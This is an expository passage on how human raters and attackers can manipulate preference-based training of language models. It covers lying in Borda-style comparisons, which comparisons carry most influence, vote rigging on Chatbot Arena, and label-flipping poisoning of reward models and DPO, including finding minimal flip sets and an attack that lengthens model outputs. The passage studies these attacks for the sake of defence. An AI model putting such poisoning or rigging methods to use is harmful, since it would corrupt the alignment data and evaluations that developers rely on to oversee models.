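With three possible winners, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem now applies to rules that pool raters, so other deterministic rules have the same flaw in some form. They differ in how much a rater can achieve by lying.

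*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures this by the number of extra honest copies of a vote that would do at least as well for the voter as their best lie. Under the Borda count with $m$ candidates, that number is $m-2$ in the worst case, however many people vote. With three responses, then, a lie is worth at most one extra honest copy. The invented example reaches that limit. The honest threshold is 4% of the others' weight, measured as $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, and the burying threshold is 2%, so the lie has exactly the same effect as doubling the rater's honest labels.

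A rater with 2% of the comparisons could therefore put A first without lying by honestly labelling twice as many, which would raise their share to 3.9%. Berker and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison to voters, because adding honest votes requires no knowledge of what anyone else prefers. However, few raters can decide how much of a dataset they label, and lying takes no extra time.

The lie becomes more effective as the number of responses grows. If A and B remain 0.04 apart and all the other responses are far behind, a rater who prefers A, then B, needs 3.85% of the comparisons when honest, regardless of $m$. Ranking B last, which requires reversing $m-2$ preferences, lowers this to $0.04/(m-1+0.04)$, or about 1% with five responses and 0.44% with ten.

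Those additional responses can simply be paraphrases of existing ones. Halpern and colleagues point out that candidates sampled from a language model often include several phrasings of the same answer, and that Bradley–Terry fits are sensitive to these near-duplicates. If the example included a paraphrase of C that raters treated exactly like C, the burying threshold would fall from 1.96% to 1.3%, even though no one's preferences had changed.

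Sources disagree about whether Borda is unusually easy to manipulate. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* argues that systems based on average or low ranks are very susceptible to strategic voting and that burying is rarely a problem under minimax, which scores each candidate by its worst pairwise result. It reaches the same figure of $m-2$ but counts it against Borda. Berker and colleagues prove that no rule that treats voters equally and lets any candidate win can guarantee a lower figure for every number of voters. For rules that depend only on who beats whom in each pair, the worst case grows in proportion to the number of voters.

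The two positions are compatible because one concerns how often lies succeed and the other concerns how much the most effective lie can gain. Some developers replace each pair's labels with the majority choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues note that the fit then ranks responses by the number of pairwise contests they win. In the invented example, burying would gain the rater nothing under this procedure at a share of 2%, because B would still have majorities over both A and C. The rater would need a share of 3.85% to overturn B's majority over A, whether or not they lied about C. In other data sets, a single vote could flip a contest and with it the overall winner, so a lie could outweigh many honest votes.

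Developers have fewer rules to choose from than voting theory offers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, among rules that award points by rank, only Borda can be calculated from pooled pairwise win rates. Plurality, for instance, requires knowing each rater's first choice, which the pooled rates don't contain.

### What the rater has to know

In the two-response case, the rater could exaggerate without knowing anything about the others. Burying depends more on the others' answers, but the rater still needs little information about how they compare A and B. With C at 80–20 against both, a rater with 2% of the comparisons changes the winner by burying only if the others choose A over B between 47.96% and 48.98% of the time. A rater who thought every rate from 40% to 60% equally likely would give this about a 5% chance. At rates outside the narrower range, burying doesn't change the winner,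 so misjudging A against B does the rater no harm.

Being wrong about C can make the outcome worse. Suppose the others still choose A over B 48% of the time, but choose A over C only 49% of the time and B over C 50% of the time.

| Response | Others alone | With honest answers ($\alpha=2\%$) | With C chosen over B ($\alpha=2\%$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9700 | 0.9906 | 0.9906 |
| B | 1.0200 | 1.0196 | 0.9996 |
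| C | 1.0100 | 0.9898 | 1.0098 |

The true race was between B and C, and by burying B to help A, the rater has elected C, their own last choice. The burying rater gives A two wins and C one, so C finishes above A only if its total among the other raters exceeds A's by more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, or 0.0204 at a share of 2%. A rater who is sure that C is less popular than A can therefore bury B without risk, provided that nobody else is burying B.

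When the rater isn't sure which situation they are in, whether to bury depends on how they value the middle response. Suppose they believe one of the two invented situations is true. If the true rewards for A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0, burying gains them 2 in the first situation and loses them 1 in the second, so burying is worthwhile if they think the first has a probability above one third. If the rewards are 3, 2 and 0, the gain is 1 and the loss is 2, and the required probability rises to two thirds. Burying is therefore most tempting for raters who see little difference between B and C.

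People who share the rater's views are another source of error. Slinko and White (2013), in *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?*, give a Borda election with four voters as an example. Two voters rank the candidates a, b, c, one ranks them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. Honest votes give a 4 points, b 5 and c 3, so b wins. If one of the first two voters ranks b last instead, all three candidates have 4 points, and a, their favourite, wins the tie-break. If both do it, c wins with 5 points, although both voters like it least.

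Slinko and White call a strategic vote safe if, assuming everyone else is honest, it can't leave the voter worse off however many like-minded voters also cast it. They prove that every rule covered by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem offers some voter a safe and successful lie in some situation. The invented close race is one such situation. C is far behind, and every rater with the ranking A, B, C still chooses A over C, so any number of them could bury B without electing C. Overshooting is a danger only when the third response is a serious contender.

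Raters on a labelling job have no opinion polls and usually see only the responses in front of them, so it is hard for them to tell which response is ahead in a close race. But they can often easily recognize a response that few people will like, such as one that breaks off halfway or answers the wrong question, and burying is safe when they have a response like that to use.

### When some pairs are compared more often

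Everything so far has relied on raters comparing every pair equally often. With unequal numbers of comparisons, a plain sum of win rates no longer determines the order. The first-order conditions for A and B show what takes its place. With $n_{AB}$, $n_{AC}$ and $n_{BC}$ comparisons of the three pairs, A gets the higher reward if

$$\left(\frac{n_{AB}}{n_{AC}}+\frac{n_{AB}}{n_{BC}}\right)\left(p_{AB}-\tfrac12\right)+p_{AC}-p_{BC}>0.$$

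When the numbers are equal, the first bracket is 2 and the condition reduces to comparing win totals. The bracket determines how much the direct contest between the two responses counts relative to their records against C, and burying works only through those records.

If raters in the example compare B with C only a tenth as often as the other pairs, and the rater still supplies the same share of every pair's comparisons, the bracket becomes 11. The honest threshold remains 3.85%, because honest answers leave A and B with equal records against C, but the burying threshold rises from 1.96% to 3.27%, which removes most of the advantage from lying. If raters instead compare A with B a tenth as often as the other pairs, the bracket becomes 0.2 and the burying threshold falls to 0.36% of the comparisons.

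The link to Borda still partly holds. Halpern and colleagues prove a version in which developers draw both responses in each pair from one distribution, which may favour some responses over others. The fit then ranks responses by their chance of beating a random draw from that distribution. With three responses, any set of positive comparison counts matches some such distribution, but with four or more it usually doesn't, and the theorem then gives no guarantee about the order.

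How developers collect labels determines which of these cases applies. Because reward data is sparse, many raters who see A against B never get to choose C over B. Some developers instead ask raters to rank a whole set of responses and convert each ranking into pairwise choices. Every pair in the set then appears equally often, and a rater can lower B's score by dishonestly ranking it last.

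## Which comparisons give a rater the most influence

With three responses, how much a rater gained by lying depended partly on how often raters compared each pair. In a larger set, many pairs have few comparisons or none, and some of the raters' answers move the fitted rewards much further than others. We can find out which ones by using a comparison graph, where each response is a point and a line joins any two responses that raters have compared. We assume that each response has its own free reward parameter, rather than a reward computed from features it shares with other responses.

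### The effect of one changed answer

Suppose a rater changes one answer from B to A. A's total rises by one win and B's falls by one, while the number of comparisons stays the same. The fitted rewards then have to shift until the model predicts the new totals. Write $\delta_i$ for the shift in response $i$'s reward and $p_{ij}$ for the fitted chance that $i$ beats $j$. The logistic function has slope $p(1-p)$, so a small shift changes $i$'s predicted wins over $j$ by $c_{ij}(\delta_i-\delta_j)$, where

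$$c_{ij}=n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}).$$

Matching the new totals requires

$$\sum_j c_{ij}(\delta_i-\delta_j)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } i=A,\\ -1 & \text{if } i=B,\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In matrix form this is $L\delta=e_A-e_B$, where $e_A$ is the vector with a 1 for A and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $L$, called the *graph Laplacian*, has the sum of $i$'s weights in the $i$-th diagonal position and $-c_{ij}$ off the diagonal. $L$ has no ordinary inverse, because adding the same constant to every $\delta_i$ leaves every gap unchanged. Its pseudo-inverse $L^{+}$ gives the solution whose shifts sum to zero, so $\delta=L^{+}(e_A-e_B)$.

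The same equations describe an electrical circuit. Each compared pair is a wire that conducts better when $c_{ij}$ is larger, the changed answer sends one unit of current into A and out of B, and the shifts in reward are the voltages. The voltage difference between A and B is their *effective resistance*, the resistance of a single wire that could replace the whole network between them. It is low when many comparisons connect A and B, directly or through other responses, and high when few do.

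Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, use this circuit analogy to study estimation error. Two standard facts about circuits that they rely on also apply to a rater's influence. First, changing a comparison moves the gap between the two responses compared at least as much as any other gap. Second, adding wires never raises the resistance between two points, so extra comparisons anywhere in the graph never increase the effect of one answer, as long as the fitted win rates stay the same.

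With 100 comparisons per pair and equal rewards, every weight is $100\times0.25=25$. If no other path joins A and B, flipping one answer shifts their reward gap by $1/25=0.04$. A third response, compared equally often with both, adds an indirect path of two weights in series, equivalent to a single weight of 12.5, and the shift falls to $1/37.5\approx0.027$. With ten responses, where every pair is compared 100 times, there are eight such indirect paths between A and B, and the shift is $1/125=0.008$.

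Effective resistance also measures how uncertain a gap is. Han and colleagues prove that, for a large, sufficiently connected graph, the error in a fitted gap is approximately normal with variance equal to the effective resistance. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, find that the relative error in estimated quality scales with the square root of the graph's resistance. A developer can therefore estimate how far one flipped answer would move a gap by squaring the gap's standard error.

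| Pair with 100 comparisons | Shift in the gap from one flipped answer | Standard error of the gap | Flips that move it by one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other path, 50–50 | 0.040 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Among three responses, all equal | 0.027 | 0.16 | 6 |
| Among ten responses, all equal | 0.008 | 0.09 | 11 |
| No other path, 95–5 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 2 |

### Bridges and lopsided pairs

Some comparisons are the only link between two parts of a graph. Suppose there are two groups of five responses, and every pair within a group has been compared 100 times. The only link between the groups is a set of 20 comparisons between one response from each, which split 10–10. All the fitted rewards are equal.

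Only the bridge comparisons determine one group's level relative to the other. When the first-order conditions for one group are added up, each comparison inside the group contributes one win to both the actual and the predicted total. These terms cancel, so the predicted split on the bridge must equal the actual one. If four answers change and the split goes from 10–10 to 14–6, the gap between the two bridging responses goes from 0 to $\log(14/6)\approx0.85$. The gaps inside each group stay the same, so all 25 gaps between members of different groups shift by 0.85.

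Those four answers are 0.2% of the 2,020 comparisons. Flipping four answers about a pair inside one group would move that pair's gap by only about 0.06. A bridge like this could arise if a developer adds a batch of responses from a newer model and compares only a few of them with the old ones.

Flipping one answer also moves the reward gap more on lopsided pairs, because each comparison's weight, $p(1-p)$, is small when one response nearly always wins. At 95–5, 100 comparisons have a total weight of 4.75, compared with 25 at an even split, and one flip moves the gap by about 0.21. Adding another win for the favourite moves the gap by only about 0.01, because the model already gave that result a 95% probability, while adding a loss moves it by about 0.18.

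A large change in the reward gap does not always produce a large change in the policy. With two responses, $\beta=1$, and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, flipping one comparison in 100 moves the policy by one percentage point, whether the pair is lopsided or evenly split. Lopsided pairs give a rater a lot of influence when their gap also determines how two strong responses compare.

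Suppose A and B each beat a poor response C by 98 to 2, and no one has compared A with B. The model scores them equally. If one answer changes so that A beats C by 99 to 1, the odds of A over C rise from 49 to 99, and the model predicts that A would beat B 67% of the time. With an even reference policy and $\beta=1$, A's probability rises from 49.5% to 66%, and B's falls to 33%. One answer out of 200 has made A twice as likely as B, although it gives no information about B.

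Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, describe this sensitivity in general. They write the predicted chance that one option beats another as a function of each option's chance against a third, and prove that when those chances are near 0 or 1, small changes in them can have arbitrarily large effects on the prediction. In their example, A beats C with probability 0.99 and C beats B with probability 0.02. If training gives 0.9801 instead of 0.99, the predicted chance that A beats B is 0.50. If it gives 0.9999, the predicted chance is 0.995 by their formula (the paper prints 0.96). They study random variation in training, but a rater who always chooses A over C pushes the fitted probability in the same way.

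### When a moved reward is worth something

What the rater gains from a shift depends on the policy. Let $v_k$ be the rater's true reward for response $k$, $\pi_k$ the trained policy's probability of producing it, and $U$ the rater's current payoff. Differentiating the formula for the trained policy gives

$$\Delta U\approx\frac1\beta\sum_k \pi_k\,(v_k-U)\,\delta_k.$$

Raising a response's reward increases its probability and reduces the probability of every other response by the same proportion. This helps the rater if the response is worth more to them than their current expected payoff. The effect is proportional to the response's probability, so raising the reward of a response that the policy almost never produces barely changes the rater's payoff.

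In the bridge example, suppose $\beta=1$ and the rater values each response in the first group at 1 and each in the second at 0. If the reference policy gives each group half the probability, the four changed answers raise the first group's share from 50% to 70%, and the rater gains 0.20. If it gives the first group only 1%, the same answers raise that share to 2.3%, and the rater gains 0.013. Without a KL penalty, the rater gains only if the shift puts the first group's best response above the second group's.

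A rater's most useful comparison may therefore not involve their favourite. Suppose the policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the rater values them at 1, 0 and 3. Each pair has been compared 100 times, and the fitted rewards are equal.

| One answer changed | Change in payoff ($\beta=1$) |
|---|---|
| From B to A | +0.0062 |
| From B to C | +0.0036 |
| From A to C | −0.0026 |

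The rater likes C best but gains most by choosing A over B. Choosing C over A leaves the rater worse off, because it makes A less likely and most of the probability A loses goes to B. The rater would gain by reversing their preference and choosing A over C. The reason differs from that in burying: the rater is supporting an acceptable response that the policy can be made to produce more often, at the expense of a better one that it hardly ever produces.

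Solving one linear system gives the value to the rater of changing the answer on any pair. The system is $Lh=g$, where $g_k=\pi_k(v_k-U)/\beta$, and changing an answer from $b$ to $a$ is worth about $h_a-h_b$. This value depends on both how far the answer moves the rewards and how much the rater cares about the result, so the pair with the highest effective resistance may not have the highest value.

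### Evidence from leaderboards

Researchers can test these effects on real data from leaderboards that fit a Bradley–Terry model to votes. The best known of these is Chatbot Arena, where users submit prompts and vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. Each language model is one item with its own score, as in the theory above, but the outcome of interest is its rank instead of a policy.

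Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes need to be removed to change the top-ranked model. They estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, removed the votes that most favoured the existing order, and refitted the scores to check the result. On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

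| Data | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The influence formula in their appendix has an extra factor of $p(1-p)$ compared with the standard one. They refitted the scores each time, so every reported change of leader is real, but a smaller set of votes might sometimes have been enough to change the leader.

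A rater can't delete other people's votes, but the result still applies to misreporting because flipping a vote is equivalent to removing it and adding the opposite one, and both steps change the gap in the same direction. If the people who cast those two votes had chosen the other answer, the leader would also have changed.

Both votes were upsets in which one of the GPT-4 versions lost to a much weaker model, which fits the analysis of lopsided pairs. In a large, evenly compared set, removing a loss to the direct rival changes the gap twice as much per unit of surprise as removing a loss to a much weaker model, because it raises one rival and lowers the other. But a loss to an equal is only about half as surprising as a loss to a model that almost never wins, so the two kinds of vote have similar influence. Unequal numbers of comparisons can make either kind more influential.

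This gives a single voter less power than the result may suggest. Huang and colleagues picked the votes after seeing all the data, and the leaders were almost tied. If a model had 5,000 comparisons with a typical $p(1-p)$ of 0.2, removing two upset losses would raise its score by about 0.002, enough to beat an otherwise equal model 50.05% of the time. When they removed every game involving the second-placed model, the number of votes needed to change the leader rose from 2 to 38. It rose to 63 when they removed the games of the second- to fifth-placed models. Removing 1% of the votes at random, about 575, left the leader in place in 77 of 100 trials. The two votes were decisive because of the particular comparisons they recorded, which a voter could hardly have identified in advance.

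MT-bench was the most robust of the language-model rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it has 80 carefully designed questions and 58 expert-level labelers. It also has only six models, which leaves more room between them. Even so, the labelers cast 3,355 votes, or about 58 each, so the 92 votes that decide the leader are fewer than two average labelers cast together. But two labelers are unlikely to have cast all 92 of the most influential votes.

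Close scores are common. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model on the site now called Arena beats the twentieth only 58% of the time. Their rewards therefore differ by 0.32, an average of about 0.017 between adjacent places. The paper gives tens to hundreds of votes per pair as typical. If twenty nearly equal models had 100 votes per pair, flipping one vote between two of them would change the gap in their rewards by 0.004. Four or five flips would then be enough to move a model above its neighbour.

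Huang and colleagues recommend that arenas ask voters how confident they are, and note that the fit could weight each vote by that confidence. This is sensible when raters' errors are honest, but it would give strategic raters a new way to exaggerate, because anyone could multiply the effect of a vote by claiming to be certain.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated deliberate misreporting by adding votes to a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. After 20,000 new comparisons, voting only in those that included a chosen target model raised it by about 4 places on average. Choosing votes to help the target in every comparison raised it by about 10.

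In another test, the target did not appear in any of the new comparisons, yet it still rose by 5 or 6 places from 92nd. Min and colleagues explain that past votes connect the scores, so any new vote can affect any model. This does not always hold for scores. If all models have equal scores and equal numbers of comparisons, a vote between two of them does not change any other model's score relative to the average. But a model's rank also depends on its rivals' scores. When a model just above the target loses to a third model, the target can overtake it even if the target's own score stays the same.

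A vote has much less effect on a model's rank when it compares two other models, which explains why the two studies seem to disagree. Huang and colleagues were looking for the smallest sets of votes, so every vote they had to remove involved at least one of the models that changed places. In Min and colleagues' study, about 310 of 20,000 comparisons include the target if the site draws pairs evenly from 129 models. Voting for the target in those and abstaining from the rest raised the 92nd-placed model by 5 places, about as much as 20,000 votes that didn't include it. A vote on the target was therefore worth roughly sixty votes on other models.

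When Min and colleagues added up to 100,000 honest votes from other users, the target lost only about one place of its gain. They also tried discarding upsets, which they defined as votes against a model that the existing scores gave more than a 70% chance of winning. This cut the gain from about 10 places to 6 or 7. The filter removes the votes with the most influence per answer, but it also removes honest upsets. If an honest population chooses the weaker model 25% of the time, discarding those votes makes the new data look unanimous, which exaggerates the stronger model's advantage.

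### Raters who are assigned pairs, choose them or skip them

Whether a rater can use a weak link depends on who chooses the pairs they label. In the bridge example, about 1% of the comparisons are on the bridge. If a rater adds twenty answers on pairs assigned in proportion to the existing data, on average 0.2 of them fall on the bridge, which would move the gap between the groups by only about 0.02. A rater who can choose pairs can put all twenty on the bridge. The split then goes from 10–10 to 30–10, the gap becomes $\log 3\approx1.10$, and with an even reference policy and $\beta=1$, the rater's preferred group gets 75% of the probability.

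A developer can remove most of this advantage by assigning the pairs that raters compare. Collecting more comparisons at the bridge also helps. If the bridge had started with 200 evenly split answers instead of 20, the same twenty votes would have moved the gap by 0.18.

Research on other ways of combining comparisons supports the idea that a manipulator can change a ranking just by choosing which comparisons to add. *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a manipulator with complete information could put a chosen item at the top by inserting, deleting or flipping comparisons. In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the manipulator was much closer to a rater's position. It could only add comparisons as the data came in, without knowing what would follow, but it could still change the ranking. Both papers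 tested HodgeRank, which fits scores by least squares using a Laplacian pseudo-inverse, and RankCentrality, which uses a random walk. Their results don't show how large the effect would be in a Bradley–Terry fit.

A rater who can skip assigned pairs has some of the power of one who chooses the pairs, but needs more time. Such a rater would have to look at about 2,000 pairs to answer twenty bridge comparisons. Skipping that many would be conspicuous on most labelling jobs, though perhaps less so on a public site.

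Skipping is also useful to a rater who doesn't want to lie. Suppose the model predicts that $a$ beats $b$ with probability $p$, and use the values $h$ from the earlier calculation. A new answer for $a$ is worth $(1-p)(h_a-h_b)$, and a new answer for $b$ is worth $-p\,(h_a-h_b)$. An honest random rater who chooses $a$ with probability $s$ can therefore expect

$$(s-p)\,(h_a-h_b).$$

When $h_a$ is larger, an honest answer helps the rater only if they favour $a$ more strongly than the fitted model does. The earlier rater who chose a popular response 73% of the time, when the others chose it 90% of the time, would therefore do better to skip the pair. Under the deterministic benchmark, so would the rater whose favourite was the rare response C when asked to compare C with A. Neither rater gives a false answer by skipping, but each gives the developer only the answers that help that rater.

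A rater who is willing to lie gains less from skipping comparisons. Unless $h_a$ and $h_b$ are equal, one of the two answers always raises the payoff, at least for small changes, so giving that answer is better than abstaining. Consistent with this, Min and colleagues found that using every comparison to help the 92nd-placed target raised it about twice as far as abstaining from comparisons that didn't include it.

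Abstaining from comparisons without the target worked better than answering them carelessly. The target rose 5 places when the voter abstained, 3 when the voter answered at random, and 2 when the voter called every one a tie. In the test where the target never appeared, ties and random votes each lowered it 3 places, while abstaining left its rank unchanged. Ties and random votes make unequal models look more alike, which lifts weak models past a target that is itself low in the ranking.

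## Linear reward models: how few changed labels reach a chosen outcome

A working reward model computes rewards from the text instead of learning a separate reward for each response. The simplest such model uses a weighted sum of *features*, a list of numbers $\phi(y)$ that describes each response $y$. The reward is $\theta\cdot\phi(y)$, where $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. A feature might record how detailed a response is or whether it cites a source.

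Developers usually take the features from a language model. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) analyses a design in which the developer replaces the model's last layer, which picks words, with a layer of weights on the few thousand numbers that fed into it. If a rater's answer raises the weight on citing sources, every response that cites a source gets a higher reward, including responses to prompts that no rater has seen.

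### What the fit keeps from the labels

For comparison $i$, let $d_i$ be the first response's features minus the second's, and let $o_i$ be $1$ if the rater chose the first response and $-1$ otherwise. The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is then

$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_i\log\sigma(o_i\,\theta\cdot d_i)=\tfrac12\,\theta\cdot\sum_i o_i d_i-\sum_i\log\!\big(e^{\theta\cdot d_i/2}+e^{-\theta\cdot d_i/2}\big).$$

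The labels appear only in the sum $\sum_i o_i d_i$, which adds up the winner's features minus the loser's over all comparisons. The last term depends on which pairs raters compared but not on which response won. If every response has a feature of its own, the sum lists each response's wins minus its losses, which gives the earlier result that only win totals matter.

Two sets of answers on the same pairs therefore produce the same model whenever their sums agree. Suppose responses have two features, detail and sources, each either 0 or 1. The responses in one pair differ only in detail, and those in another differ only in sources. In a third pair, one response has both features and the other has neither. One rater chooses the detailed response, then the sourced response, then the response with neither. Another rater makes the opposite choice in every pair. Both sets of answers sum to zero,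 so they produce the same fitted model.

### A feature that rarely varies

Changing one label always changes the sum by twice that pair's feature difference. How far the weights then move depends on the rest of the data, through the matrix

$$H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top},$$

where $p_i$ is the fitted chance that the first response wins. Flipping label $i$ shifts the weights by about $-o_i H^{-1}d_i$. With one feature per response, $H$ is the graph Laplacian from the circuit analogy. Here it measures how much evidence the data hold about each feature, and a feature that seldom differs between the two responses has little.

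Suppose an invented data set has 104 comparisons. In 100 of them, the responses differ only in detail, and the more detailed one wins 50. In the other four, they differ only in whether they give sources, and the one with sources wins two. The fitted weights on detail and sources are therefore both zero.

| One label changed | New split | New weight | New weight with a penalty of $\tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ |
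|---|---|---|---|
| To the detailed response | 51–49 | 0.040 on detail | 0.038 |
| To the sourced response | 3–1 | 1.10 on sources | 0.51 |

The label about sources moves its weight 27 times as far. With $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that cites a source half the time, the trained policy would cite a source 75% of the time on every prompt. The rater changed less than 1% of all labels, but a quarter of the labels on pairs where sources varied.

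For the detail feature, the other labels dilute the effect of the change, as they did when similar pairs shared one reward gap. Penalizing large weights helps most where data are scarcest. Collecting more comparisons in which the rare feature varies helps there too, and such coverage also matters for raters' incentives.

With shared features, a rater can also gain by reversing an answer even when every prompt has only two responses. Suppose a rater values detail at 2 and sources at 1, and labels one additional pair, a detailed response without sources and a brief response with them. The rater prefers the detailed response. Choosing it gives learned weights of 0.016 on detail and −0.40 on sources, while choosing the brief one gives −0.016 and 0.40. If half of all prompts offer a choice about detail and half a choice about sources, choosing the brief response raises the rater's payoff from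 0.704 to 0.796.

The rater loses a little on detail, where one label has almost no effect, and gains a lot on sources. This works only if prompts offering the trade-off they labelled are uncommon. If such prompts were as common as each of the other two kinds, reversing the label would leave the rater slightly worse off.

### The smallest set of flips

It is harder to determine how few labels would have to change for training to produce a particular model. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study this for DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They assume a *log-linear* policy, which produces each response with probability proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi(y)}$ for some features $\psi$. The normalizing constants cancel within a pair, so DPO becomes the same kind of fit, with $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$ as the weights and $d_i$ as the difference in $\psi$.

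Flipping label $i$ provably changes the gradient of the DPO loss by $\beta o_i d_i$, whatever the current parameters. For example, if the model gives the recorded answer a 90% chance, the original label contributes to the gradient at a tenth of its full strength, because the model already assigns that answer a high probability. The flipped label contributes nine tenths in the opposite direction, so the total change is $\beta o_i d_i$. If the model gave the recorded answer a 50% chance, each label would contribute half, and the total change would be the same.

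Changing a label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, but the resulting movement in the parameters can vary, as the two-feature example showed. Yang and colleagues prove the same identity for linear reward models. For a neural network whose features change during training, the shift depends on the current parameters, and cancelling the gradient at a target no longer guarantees that training will end there.

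Because the shifts are fixed, one can write down exactly what a successful set of flips must do. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the unaltered loss at the target parameters. Training ends at the target if the flips cancel this gradient:

$$\sum_{i\in F}\beta\, o_i d_i=-g^\dagger .$$

The task is to find the smallest set $F$ of labels that satisfies this. Each label is either flipped or not, so a hundred comparisons allow about $10^{30}$ combinations. With a single feature, the task is the subset-sum problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Yang and colleagues describe the general task as NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Even deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard, and often none exists.

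It is easier to show that a small set cannot work. If no feature vector is longer than 1, one flip moves the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so reaching the target takes at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips. A sharper test uses the length $B$ of the largest single shift and the largest absolute cosine $\mu$ between any two shifts. No $K$ flips can bring the gradient at the target within $\varepsilon$ of zero if

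$$\big(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon\big)^2>B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big),\qquad \lVert g^\dagger\rVert>\varepsilon.$$

When all the shifts are perpendicular ($\mu=0$), a hundred flips move the gradient at most ten times as far as one flip, but when some are parallel ($\mu=1$), the test has to allow for a movement a hundred times as far. Data are therefore easiest to steer when many comparisons depend on the same feature.

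In one test, Yang and colleagues used 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and flipped the labels on seven. Measured by the sum of absolute differences in probability, the retrained policy was 0.224 from the one trained on the original labels and about 0.012 from the target. They had constructed the target from seven flips, so a solution was certain to exist.

The general problem is difficult, but this gives developers little protection against self-interested raters, who want a higher payoff and don't need to hit an exact target. For small changes, a rater who knew the data could work out how much each flip would raise the payoff separately, as in the comparison graph, and start with the flips that raise it most.

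### Replacing one set of flips with a cheaper one

Kusaka and colleagues begin with a set of flips whose result is already known and ask how few flips could produce the same reward model. They make the problem tractable by allowing fractions. Let $u_i$ be the fraction of the labels on comparison $i$ that favour its first response, and suppose the original plan changes it by $\zeta^0_i$. A cheaper plan $\zeta$ solves

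$$\min_\zeta\sum_i|\zeta_i|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\zeta_i d_i=\sum_i\zeta^0_i d_i,\qquad 0\le u_i+\zeta_i\le 1 .$$

The equality keeps the labels' contribution to the fit unchanged. The problem is convex, and with this objective it is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. If each comparison has only one label, the fractions must be rounded to whole flips, and the match becomes approximate. The result also assumes that the features stay fixed and that the comparisons in the data vary in every direction in which responses can differ, because without that variation the labels leave some weights undetermined.

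Both of their bounds use the part of the plan that affects the fit. Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the $d_i$, and let $P=D^{+}D$, where $D^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse. The vector $P\zeta^0$ is the original plan with everything removed that cancels out in the sum. Any plan with the same effect satisfies $\zeta\cdot P\zeta^0=\lVert P\zeta^0\rVert_2^2$, and the left side cannot exceed the plan's cost times the largest entry of $P\zeta^0$. This gives the lower bound

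$$\text{minimum cost}\;\ge\;\frac{\lVert P\zeta^0\rVert_2^2}{\max_i|(P\zeta^0)_i|}.$$

For the upper bound, if $P\zeta^0$ keeps every fraction between 0 and 1, it is a valid plan, so the minimum is at most $\sum_i|(P\zeta^0)_i|$. If it exceeds those limits by $a$, while the original plan stays at least $b$ inside them, the mixture $(a\zeta^0+bP\zeta^0)/(a+b)$ is valid, and the sum of its absolute entries is an upper bound. When the original plan uses whole flips on pairs that have only one label each, $b$ is zero and this bound equals the sum for the original plan.

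Flipping pairs with larger feature differences can reduce the number of flips needed. In an invented example with one feature, ten pairs differ by 1, twenty pairs differ by ½, and the first response has won every time. The original plan flips all twenty pairs that differ by ½. Flipping the ten pairs that differ by 1 instead changes the sum by the same amount, so the minimum is 10 flips. The lower bound is also 10, and the upper bound is 13.3.

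With $n$ features and $N$ comparisons, the equality is $n$ equations in $N$ unknowns. Fewer features mean fewer equations, which leaves more freedom to replace one set of flips with a smaller one. Kusaka and colleagues prove that if a larger set of features can express everything on the data that a smaller set can, and both can express the target, the minimum number of flips under the smaller set is never higher. On synthetic data, they found that the number of flips could be reduced once there were about five comparisons per feature. The upper-bound quantity $\sum_i|(P\zeta^0)_i|$ was three to four times the lower bound.

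They then tested the method on language models trained with DPO. The original plans flipped 5% of the labels and came from RLHFPoison, an earlier attack designed to make a model's outputs longer without changing much else. The table shows how much the method reduced the number of flips and how much longer the outputs were, on average, than those of a model trained on the original labels. The number of comparisons per feature follows from the dataset and model sizes.

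| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Cut in flips | Added length, original flips | Added length, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
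| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

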